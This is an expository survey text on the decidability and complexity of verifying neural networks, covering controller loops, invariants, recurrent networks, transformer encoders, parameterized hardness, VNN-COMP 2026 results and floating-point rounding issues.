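Three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough for this proof, along with a single initial state and a target that fixes the value of one output. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough. They place the old layers side by side in one wide layer and feed each layer's output to the next through the loop, so each instruction takes seven rounds. An extra counter in the network marks every seventh round so that intermediate values can't trigger the target by accident. In this version, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

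The counters can become arbitrarily large, whereas a physical controller works in a limited range. Limiting the range doesn't make the problem decidable over the real numbers, because a number between 0 and 1 can store unlimited data in its digits. For example, 0.1202 can represent a stack with the digit 1 on top. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 1 removes that digit, while adding a new digit and dividing by 10 puts the new digit on top. Schilling and Zimmermann credit Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag with an earlier undecidability proof for networks whose activation function cuts off ReLU at 1, which keeps every neuron's output between 0 and 1.

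### Unsafe systems eventually give themselves away

For some plants, a search can at least find every violation. If there is only one initial state, a program can simulate the loop and check each new state. If there are infinitely many, it has to track sets of states. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron, a shape described by linear inequalities, to finitely many polyhedra. If the plant does the same, the program can compute the exact set of states after each step and compare it with the bad states.

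Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for every plant that a Büchi automaton can describe. A program can combine an automaton for the network with one for the plant to get an automaton for one step of the loop. Chaining k copies gives an automaton that accepts a pair of states exactly when the first leads to the second in k steps. The program then restricts the first state to the initial set and the second to the bad set, and checks whether the automaton still accepts any pair. It does this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a violation.

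This covers plants that switch between finitely many modes, only at fixed time intervals, and follow a linear rule in each mode. Adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one ahead, can be modeled this way.

Whether the loop can reach a bad state is therefore semi-decidable for these plants. If the system is unsafe, the search ends with an initial state and the number of steps from it to a bad state, but if the system is safe, the search may never end. A program can sometimes detect that a step adds no new states, and stop. For example, if the cart starts between 0 and 0.5, it is at 0 after one step and stays there. But in the counter program above, every step produces a new state, so this test never succeeds.

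No better test can prove safety for every safe system. Running such a test alongside the search for violations would decide reachability, which is impossible even for the trivial plant.

### A fixed number of steps

The question becomes decidable again if the requirement covers only a fixed number of steps. The verifier makes one copy of the network and the plant for each step and connects them. Suppose the cart has to be within 0.1 of its target after four steps, from any start between 0 and 0.9. The query is

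0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.9, x₁ = x₀ − N(x₀), …, x₄ = x₃ − N(x₃), x₄ > 0.1.

This is an ordinary query with eight ReLUs, and it is unsatisfiable. It becomes satisfiable if starts up to 0.95 are allowed, because a cart that starts at 0.95 moves to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2. Such a query belongs to linear real arithmetic (LRA) if the plant follows linear rules with finitely many cases. Tarski's theorem covers plants with polynomial rules.

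The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps, since k copies of a network with n ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. There may also be no fixed k that is enough for every start. The cart reaches its target from every start between 0 and 1 except 1 itself, but each step only doubles its distance from 1, so the number of steps needed grows without limit as the start gets closer to 1.

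Many plants can respond to the same action in more than one way. A pilot advised to climb may accelerate gently or sharply, so one state can have several successors. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express requirements about these branching futures, such as "whatever the pilot does, the aircraft can still reach a safe altitude". Full CTL is undecidable for these systems because it includes reachability, but a bounded version, in which every "eventually" or "always" is limited to a given number of steps, is decidable.

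The difficulty of verifying a controller over many steps depends on how the formula combines "in every future" and "in some future". Bounded safety means that no future of k steps contains a bad state. Its negation is true if there is at least one bad future, so the solver can choose a single successor at each step and needs only k copies of the network. Checking bounded safety is coNP-complete, like checking an ordinary output bound, as long as the number of steps counts towards the size of the problem. If the negated formula contains "in every future", each successor needs its own copy. With three successors per state, ten steps lead to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final states. Checking formulas that alternate between the two is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE contains the entire polynomial hierarchy.

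Tools for plants described by differential equations usually enclose the reachable states in a slightly larger set after each step. These tools always terminate, but each step starts from the previous enlarged set, so errors add up and the set may eventually include unsafe states that the real system never reaches. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, observe that the resulting guarantees cover seconds rather than minutes or hours. That is too short for a cruise control, which has to be safe for the whole trip.

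### Checking one step for all time

An invariant can turn a requirement about unlimited time into a query about one step. It is a set of states I with three properties:

- every initial state is in I,
- no bad state is in I, and
- whenever a state is in I, so is the next one.

If all three hold, the loop starts in I and can never leave it, so it never reaches a bad state. The last property leads to the query

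I(x), u = N(x), y = P(x, u), not I(y),

which contains the network once. If the query is unsatisfiable, one step has proved safety for all time.

Suppose the cart starts between 0 and 0.5 and must never stop between 0.55 and 0.65, where people cross its rail. The set 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 works, because from anywhere in it the cart moves to 0. If an engineer instead tries the set of all positions outside the crossing, the solver returns x = 0.8, from which the cart moves to 0.6. Since the cart never reaches 0.8, this result shows only that the proposed set is too large, not that the system is unsafe.

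Checking a proposed invariant of a ReLU controller is decidable if the invariant and the plant use linear or polynomial arithmetic, but the engineer still has to find the invariant.

### Invariants from control theory

For many physical systems, control theorists have already worked out which actions are safe. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses their proofs. The proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine computer commands with differential equations. They can show that a property holds after any number of control steps, even if nobody can solve the equations explicitly.

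Such a proof covers every controller that stays within a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. In the cruise control example, one car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations if certain conditions on distance and relative speed hold. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof that any controller within this envelope always avoids a collision. The proof also supplies an invariant.

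An existing tool, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula that says whether a new command is permitted in the current state. VerSAILLE asks a network verifier for a state that

- lies in the invariant, and
- makes the network choose a command that the formula does not permit.

If no such state exists, the network always stays within the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof also applies to it. The query contains no differential equations because the earlier proof already covers them. Teuber and colleagues prove that this inference is correct for a wide range of networks, including sigmoid networks, although the query may not be decidable for those.

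The distance that a car needs to brake grows with the square of its speed, so these queries usually contain polynomials, which most network verifiers don't accept. A second method, Mosaic, therefore encloses each polynomial condition between linear ones and passes the resulting linear problem to an ordinary verifier. A counterexample to the linear problem may not be a counterexample to the original one, but it lies in a region where the ReLU network is linear. Within that region, Mosaic replaces the network with its linear formula and checks the original polynomials exactly. The only variables in this check are the network's inputs, however many neurons the network has. Mosaic is complete, so it stops with the correct answer on every such query.

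Mosaic also avoids splitting the formula into needless cases. For the aircraft experiment, Teuber and colleagues estimate that a simple translation could produce up to 39 trillion linear queries, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000.

That experiment used a version of the collision-avoidance system that gives only vertical advice. It has a separate network, with 270 ReLUs in six layers, for each previous piece of advice. The researchers took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier proof and considered intruders in level flight. Two aircraft count as too close if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

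| Previous advice | Result | Total time (hours) | First counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 0.36 |
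| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 0.53 |

The unsafe cases took hours because the tool listed every region that contains a counterexample, up to 49,428 for a single network, instead of stopping at the first counterexample. In one counterexample, the network's advice to the pilot changes from climbing to descending, which brings the aircraft too close six seconds later. The "safe" results leave out the advice "clear of conflict" and hold only for intruders in level flight. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the researchers found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

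Completeness mattered in practice for the network that follows "do not climb", where the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples that only the exact check could rule out.

Cruise control was much quicker to verify. The tool needed between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or list all the counterexamples, depending on the size of the network and the approximation. In another case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in the wind. The network performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range because it could fail in rare gusts.

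### Searching for an invariant

If nobody has worked out an invariant, a program can look for one. The usual approach is to fix its form and leave some numbers open. For the cart, the form could be 0 ≤ x ≤ c, and the question becomes whether

there is a c such that, for all x, the three properties hold.

This formula has an "exists" before a "for all". For the cart it belongs to LRA, so quantifier elimination can decide it.

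Even so, a search through all possible forms would sometimes fail, because some safe loops with a ReLU network and the trivial plant have no invariant that an LRA formula can describe. If every safe loop of this kind had one, a program could eventually confirm every safe system by listing all LRA formulas and checking each one, but no program can confirm them all. The same argument applies to polynomial formulas.

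Control engineers often look for a function instead of a set. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. It can show that a system settles at its target. For the cart, V(x) = x works from any start between 0 and 0.9, since 2x − 1 is less than x whenever x is less than 1. V does not fall at x = 1, which is where the cart gets stuck. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign indicates whether a state belongs to an invariant, and it can show that a system stays away from bad states.

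Network verifiers don't accept queries with "exists" before "for all", so programs usually split the search into two parts. One part proposes values for the undetermined numbers, and the other runs an ordinary query for a state where those values fail. If it finds one, the next proposal must also work for that state. Researchers call this counterexample-guided synthesis.

The loop always stops if there are finitely many proposals, for example if c must be a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1. Each counterexample rules out at least the proposal it refutes, so the loop in this example stops after at most 101 rounds.

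The procedure may run forever if there are infinitely many possible proposals. For example, suppose the cart starts between 0 and 0.5, and the program always proposes the smallest c that the counterexamples still allow. It first proposes c = 0. The solver returns x = 0.25, an initial state outside the set, so the program proposes c = 0.25. The solver then returns 0.375, then 0.4375, always halfway between the latest proposal and 0.5. The proposals approach 0.5 but never reach it, although every c from 0.5 up to just below 0.55 would be correct.

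One remedy is to learn more from each counterexample. The procedure of Reynolds and colleagues would add the condition for the end of the range, x = 0.5, instead of the number the solver returned. This gives c ≥ 0.5 immediately. There are finitely many such expressions in LRA, so the loop stops.

Another remedy is to propose the midpoint of the range that is still possible. The crossing requires c < 0.55, so the first proposal is 0.275. If the solver again returns the point halfway between the proposal and 0.5 as a counterexample, the next two proposals are about 0.469 and 0.517, and 0.517 is correct.

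This also works for several open numbers at once if each counterexample gives a linear condition on them, as it does for Lyapunov functions such as V(x) = p·x² + q·|x| with p and q open. If the program proposes the centre of gravity of the remaining range, each counterexample removes at least 36% of the range's volume, by a theorem of geometry. If the correct answers fill a ball, however small, the loop must find one before the remaining range becomes smaller than that ball. If the range does become smaller, the program can stop and report that no answer with this much room for error exists. The requirement that correct answers fill a ball resembles the margins that branch and bound needs for smooth networks.

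These arguments assume that the solver answers every query, and getting those answers is the bottleneck in practice. Many researchers now train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, so a query contains two networks. According to Teuber and colleagues, comparable work on safety over unlimited time had handled at most 30 neurons by 2024. They found that some papers on continuous-time systems didn't verify the trained certificates at all, and that the rest verified only single-layer linear controllers. They quote Dawson and colleagues, who call scalable verification of learned certificates an open problem.

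### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has its own loop because it carries a hidden state from one input to the next. When the hidden states are computed with ReLUs, it is undecidable whether any input sequence leads to an output above a given threshold. Bollig proves this by constructing a network that compares two strings.

The proof stores a string of binary digits as a fraction p in the hidden state, starting at p = 0. Reading a 0 changes p to p/2, and reading a 1 changes it to 1/2 + p/2. After 1, 1, 0, for instance, p is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary, where the digits after the point are the string in reverse. Each update is linear, and ReLUs select the right one for the current input.

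This is enough to encode Post's correspondence problem. It starts from a list of pairs of strings and asks whether one can choose pairs, in any order and with repetitions, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together. No procedure decides this for every list. In Bollig's construction, each input symbol stands for one pair, and the network keeps a fraction p for the first strings and a fraction q for the second. It then computes

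r = (1 + p − q)/2,

which is exactly 1/2 if the two strings match. (All the strings begin with 1, so different strings always give different fractions.)

The proof relies on an exact equality, but replacing it with an inequality doesn't make the problem decidable. The product r·(1 − r) is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only at r = 1/2, so asking whether some input sequence makes it at least 1/4 is the same as asking whether one makes r exactly 1/2.

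Verification is again guaranteed to terminate if each hidden neuron can output only 0 or 1. A network with n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so if the set of input symbols is finite, a program can explore them all and stop when it finds no new ones.

### Transformer encoders

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also accept inputs of varying length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders that read a whole string and either accept or reject it, and ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one string. Many specifications reduce to this question. For example, to check that an encoder accepts only inputs in which every key is followed by a value, one looks for an accepted input with a missing value.

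The main component of a transformer is attention. At each position in the string, the network scores all positions and takes a weighted average of their contents. Sälzer and colleagues use a simplified version called hardmax, which averages only the positions with the highest score. Real transformers usually use softmax, which gives every position some weight.

With hardmax attention and unlimited precision, the question is undecidable. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether tiles can form a triangle of some size that obeys rules about which tiles may be adjacent and has given tiles at its start and end. Each row can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the next row its memory a moment later, so a general procedure would again solve the halting problem.

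The encoder reads the triangle as one string, row by row. Its first two layers compute the row and column of each tile. In the third layer, separate attention heads attend to the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row, while small ReLU networks check the rules. The fourth layer collects the results, and the encoder accepts exactly the correct triangles.

The result still holds if the numbers' precision grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because the proof never uses more digits than that.

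Sälzer and colleagues describe two restrictions that make the question decidable. One limits the string to at most n symbols, so a program can try every string. The problem is NP-complete if the size of the input grows in proportion to n. If n is written in binary, 20 digits are enough to allow strings of a million symbols, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the analogue of NP for certificates of exponential length.

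The other restriction is arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, regardless of string length. The encoder can then distinguish only finitely many situations. If its positional encoding also repeats after a fixed period, one can cut pieces out of a very long accepted string and the encoder will still accept it. Then, if the encoder accepts any string, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

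That result covers both softmax and hardmax. Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open for encoders with unlimited precision. Real computers use a fixed number of bits, so the question is decidable for the encoders that run on them. But a procedure may have to consider exponentially long strings, and the problem is NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position markings, so no method can be fast on every encoder.

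## How do many inputs and neurons defeat a check that must terminate?

A complete solver for ReLU networks always terminates, but its work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons or inputs. Each extra neuron can double the cases for a solver that splits ReLUs, and each extra input multiplies the boxes for a solver that splits the input range.

### Regions instead of combinations

With few inputs, most of the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can't occur. Take one hidden layer of n ReLUs with two inputs. Each ReLU changes state along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and n lines cut a plane into at most

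1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. No ReLU changes state within a region. For 20 ReLUs this gives 211 regions, compared with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so 211 linear programs are enough to check any output bound.

With d inputs and n ReLUs, the number of regions can grow roughly like nᵈ, up to a maximum of 2ⁿ. It can reach this maximum when there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs. A layer of 20 ReLUs that reads a 784-pixel image can therefore produce all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions.

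A second layer divides each region further. Within a region, the first layer's outputs are linear in the inputs, so each ReLU in the second layer changes state along a flat boundary. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this in an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and stores the inequalities that describe each region and the linear formula the network computes there. Linear programs then check the specification in every region. With L hidden layers of n ReLUs each, this takes about nᴸᵈ steps, times a polynomial factor. If L and d are fixed, the time is polynomial in the size of the network.

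The exponent can still be large. The aircraft networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. One layer can cut a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers allow up to about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. That is a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off combinations of the ReLUs, but no computer could list that many regions. Solvers finish on these networks because a good relaxation can rule out a huge number of regions at once.

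### Many layers and a single input

Having few inputs helps much less when the network is deep. For example, doubling the small controller's command gives a function T(x) = 2·N(x) that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T gives two such peaks, a third copy gives four, and k copies give 2ᵏ straight pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs with one input can produce at most 21.

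Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete even if the network has only one input, between 0 and 1, and four ReLUs per layer. Earlier proofs used a separate input for each variable of a 3-SAT instance. Bournez and colleagues instead store all the variables as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 0.453125 in decimal. The layers then extract the digits one at a time and check the clauses.

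A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump. Binary digits would require a jump between 0.0111… and 0.1000…, which are the same number. Leaving the digits 0 and 2 unused creates gaps between valid codes in which the output can change gradually.

A solver may also pick an input that encodes nothing, so another part of the network computes an error that is 0 only close to the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables. This part applies the same small function once per digit, and the inputs with error 0 form a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

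With one ReLU per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three ReLUs per layer are open.

### Boxes in many dimensions

Splitting the input range has its own exponential growth. In the sigmoid example, interval reasoning needed 50 boxes to prove a limit of 1.01 for a network with one input. A grid with the same spacing has 50ᵈ boxes for d inputs:

| Inputs | Boxes with 50 per input | Boxes with 2 per input |
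|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 32 |
| 784 | about 10¹³³² | about 10²³⁶ |

The last column assumes better bounds, such as the tangents and chords that proved the same limit with two boxes. These bounds make the check easy for five inputs but don't help when the input is an image.

The 50 boxes per input may also be too few, because errors from different inputs can add up. Suppose a network adds five copies of the sigmoid example, each with its own input, and the limit is again 0.01 above the true output. The error in each copy can then be only a fifth of that margin, so its boxes must be five times narrower. The grid needs 250⁵ boxes, or about 977 billion.

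Solvers split only the boxes they can't resolve, rather than using a uniform grid, and they can leave an input unsplit if it hardly affects the output. This works well for the five inputs of the aircraft networks. For images, solvers usually split ReLUs instead, because a small change to an image may leave only a few ReLUs undecided.

### Hardness in the number of inputs

Listing regions takes polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs d, but the exponent grows with d. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm avoids this growth, so that d affects only a factor multiplying a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking injectivity in networks with one hidden layer is fixed-parameter tractable, because it takes about (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial factor. Researchers had asked whether the same is true of checking an output bound.

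Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that the verification problem is W[1]-hard, even with one hidden layer. If it were fixed-parameter tractable, the clique problem would be too. This is the problem of deciding whether a group of n people includes k who all know each other. The obvious method is to check every set of k people, which takes about nᵏ steps. Most experts believe the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

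The proof uses a version in which everyone belongs to one of k teams and the group needs one member from each. The network has one input per team, whose value stands for the chosen member. Each person gets a whole number, chosen so that the sum of two numbers always identifies them. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but 1, 2 and 3 do not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. A ReLU can add two inputs, so one hidden layer is enough to test whether the two chosen people know each other. The largest possible output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable group exists, and at least 1 less if not.

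The problem gets harder with more layers. With L hidden layers, it is hard for W[L], the L-th level of a hierarchy of classes that are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Approximating the largest output within any constant factor is just as hard. The fast search for injectivity probably can't extend beyond one hidden layer, because testing injectivity with two is already as hard as showing that a graph has no clique of a given size.

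### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all regions is essentially the best possible method. Unlike their hardness proofs, this conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. AI models refuted ETH in October 2026. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs. For every ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps, times a polynomial factor.

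OpenAI also had its proof checked in the proof language Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement that Lean checked and found that it correctly expresses the result, though with a slightly weaker bound. That bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

The refutation does not make any solver faster. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

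It also does not directly give a subexponential algorithm for network queries. Translating a query into 3-SAT may produce a formula with far more variables than the network has ReLUs, which can cancel the gain.

| Result | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|
| Queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete | stands |
| They remain NP-complete with one input and four ReLUs per layer | stands |
| Checking an output bound is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | stands |
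| It is therefore not fixed-parameter tractable | still depends on FPT ≠ W[1], which has lost one supporting argument |
| Listing all regions is essentially optimal | has lost its premise |

FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, so FPT ≠ W[1] means that the clique problem is not among them. ETH would have implied this, but its failure does not disprove it, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) now derives lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] itself. The claim that listing regions is optimal may also still be true, but it needs a new proof.

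In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) from 1990. SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. Sälzer and Lange encode a formula with n variables and m clauses using only 2n + m ReLUs, so if SH is true, no complete solver can guarantee an answer within 2^(N^0.99) steps for every network with N ReLUs.

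NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time solver only if P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's assault on the impossible* that this question was still open and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have long regarded as a warm-up for it, but it does not settle P versus NP.

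### What solvers finish in practice

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries, up from 16 benchmarks the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The time limit in 2026 averaged 141 seconds per query, and all tools ran on rented computers of equal cost.

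| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Not solved | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 59% | 35% | 6% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 58% | 34% | 8% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 47% | 32% | 21% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 49% | 30% | 19% | 94 |
| Bright | 30% | 30% | 39% | 0 |
| NNV | 30% | 29% | 41% | 0 |
| CORA | 26% | 27% | 47% | 1 |
| n2v | 19% | 31% | 50% | 0 |
| ACT | 24% | 23% | 54% | 10 |
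| SuperSimple | 16% | 30% | 54% | 14 |
| nnenum | 20% | 21% | 57% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 6% | 11% | 83% | 2 |
| Agate | 8% | 0% | 64% | 955 |

"Not solved" combines timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers, which the published totals do not separate. It also includes queries from benchmarks that a tool did not enter. A late bug in Agate made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which came second, is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI system Claude Code.

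Easy queries somewhat inflate the two leading tools' percentages. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark on sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden ReLUs, and both tools solved all of them. Without these queries, the share α-β-CROWN solved falls from 94% to 91%.

The results also show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α-β-CROWN |
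|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 89% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 100% |
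| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% |

PyRAT solved 15 of the 18 queries about VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but only 8 of the 80 about the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. The VGG16 queries let between one and all of the 150,528 input values change. If few values change, or they change very little, most ReLUs stay in one state and the solver has few to split. The drone queries cover whole regions of the system's possible states.

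ACT reported proving all 200 queries about vision transformers, compared with 123 for α-β-CROWN. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" might go unnoticed.

Current frontier models are much larger than anything in the competition. Their developers rarely publish the sizes, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16. The competition includes some transformers, which are closer to language models in design, but none has more than 68 million parameters. Those in the vision transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

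### Are the hard cases rare?

Hardness proofs rely on networks that nobody would train, so the networks that engineers use might be much easier to verify. The competition's results partly support this. One of its benchmarks consists of 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, encoded as networks much like those in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 queries, but this is a modest test because random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary 3-SAT solvers. NNV found a model for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable.

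Wurm cites a result that no polynomial-time method can verify every network, even after a little random noise is added to the weights, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly. This suggests that the difficulty of verification doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights.

Small changes to a network can also make it harder to verify without affecting its outputs. A program called ReluSplitter does this by rewriting the network so that ReLUs whose state was certain become undecided. On a benchmark that mixes the rewritten networks with their originals, α-β-CROWN solved all 120 queries, but PyRAT solved 78% and NNV 48%. The difficulty of verification therefore depends partly on how a network computes its function, so engineers have some control over it.

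Better solvers have extended what can be verified. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks in 2017, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the 116-second limit per query, though part of this gain comes from faster computers.

SuperSimple gives a rough measure of what the more advanced methods add. It searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the requirement with a relaxation, but it never splits a case. α-β-CROWN uses the same software library for its relaxations, but adds branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), extra constraints that tighten the relaxation, and settings tuned to each benchmark.

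| | SuperSimple | α-β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Requirements proved | 544 | 1,982 |
| Proved, malware classifiers only | 120 | 121 |
| Proved, aircraft networks only | 54 | 139 |
| Proved, CIFAR-100 only | 0 | 127 |

The simple method finds most of the counterexamples, but most proofs need the advanced methods. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, had removed queries that a simple relaxation could prove.

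Engineers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. In interval bound training, the training program computes bounds on the outputs for a whole box around each example and penalises the network if these bounds allow a wrong answer. The network then learns weights for which simple bounds are tight. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that combines this penalty with training on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. He then ran α-β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network:

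| Images and permitted change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

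Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver proves that no permitted change alters the classification. The solver reached an answer for 95% of the 60,000 queries.

The loss of accuracy is large. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84% for the standard network here. Training for a permitted change four times as large reduces accuracy on unaltered images to 57%.

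The remaining timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For the smaller change on CIFAR-10, the standard network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide network, 66.0% against 60.3%. But if every query that timed out had ended in a proof, the wide network would be ahead, 74.6% against 72.6%.

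## Does a proof over the real numbers hold for the network that runs?

Solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers evaluate it with limited precision and round after almost every operation. Most solvers also round in their own calculations. A complete solver can therefore terminate with an answer that is false for the deployed network.

### How rounding changes a sum

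Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a limited string of binary digits and a power of two. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) the format contains only even numbers. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it to 2⁵³. The value of a sum can then depend on the order of addition:

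(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

(1 + 1) + 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ + 2.

In the upper line, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it. In the lower line, the two 1s first make 2, which is large enough to change the rounded sum. If a neuron then subtracts 2⁵³, it outputs 0 with the first order and 2 with the second, although its weights and inputs are the same. This matters in practice because processors and graphics cards may add the same numbers in different orders.

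A correct proof over the real numbers can also fail to hold for the code when the inputs are ordinary numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, its output always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. The divisor for the second input should be 16.0000029, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so the divisor rounds up to 16.0000038 and the quotient comes out too small.

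### Images at the edge of a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such failures in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a query into linear constraints with some whole-number variables and passes them to the commercial solver Gurobi.

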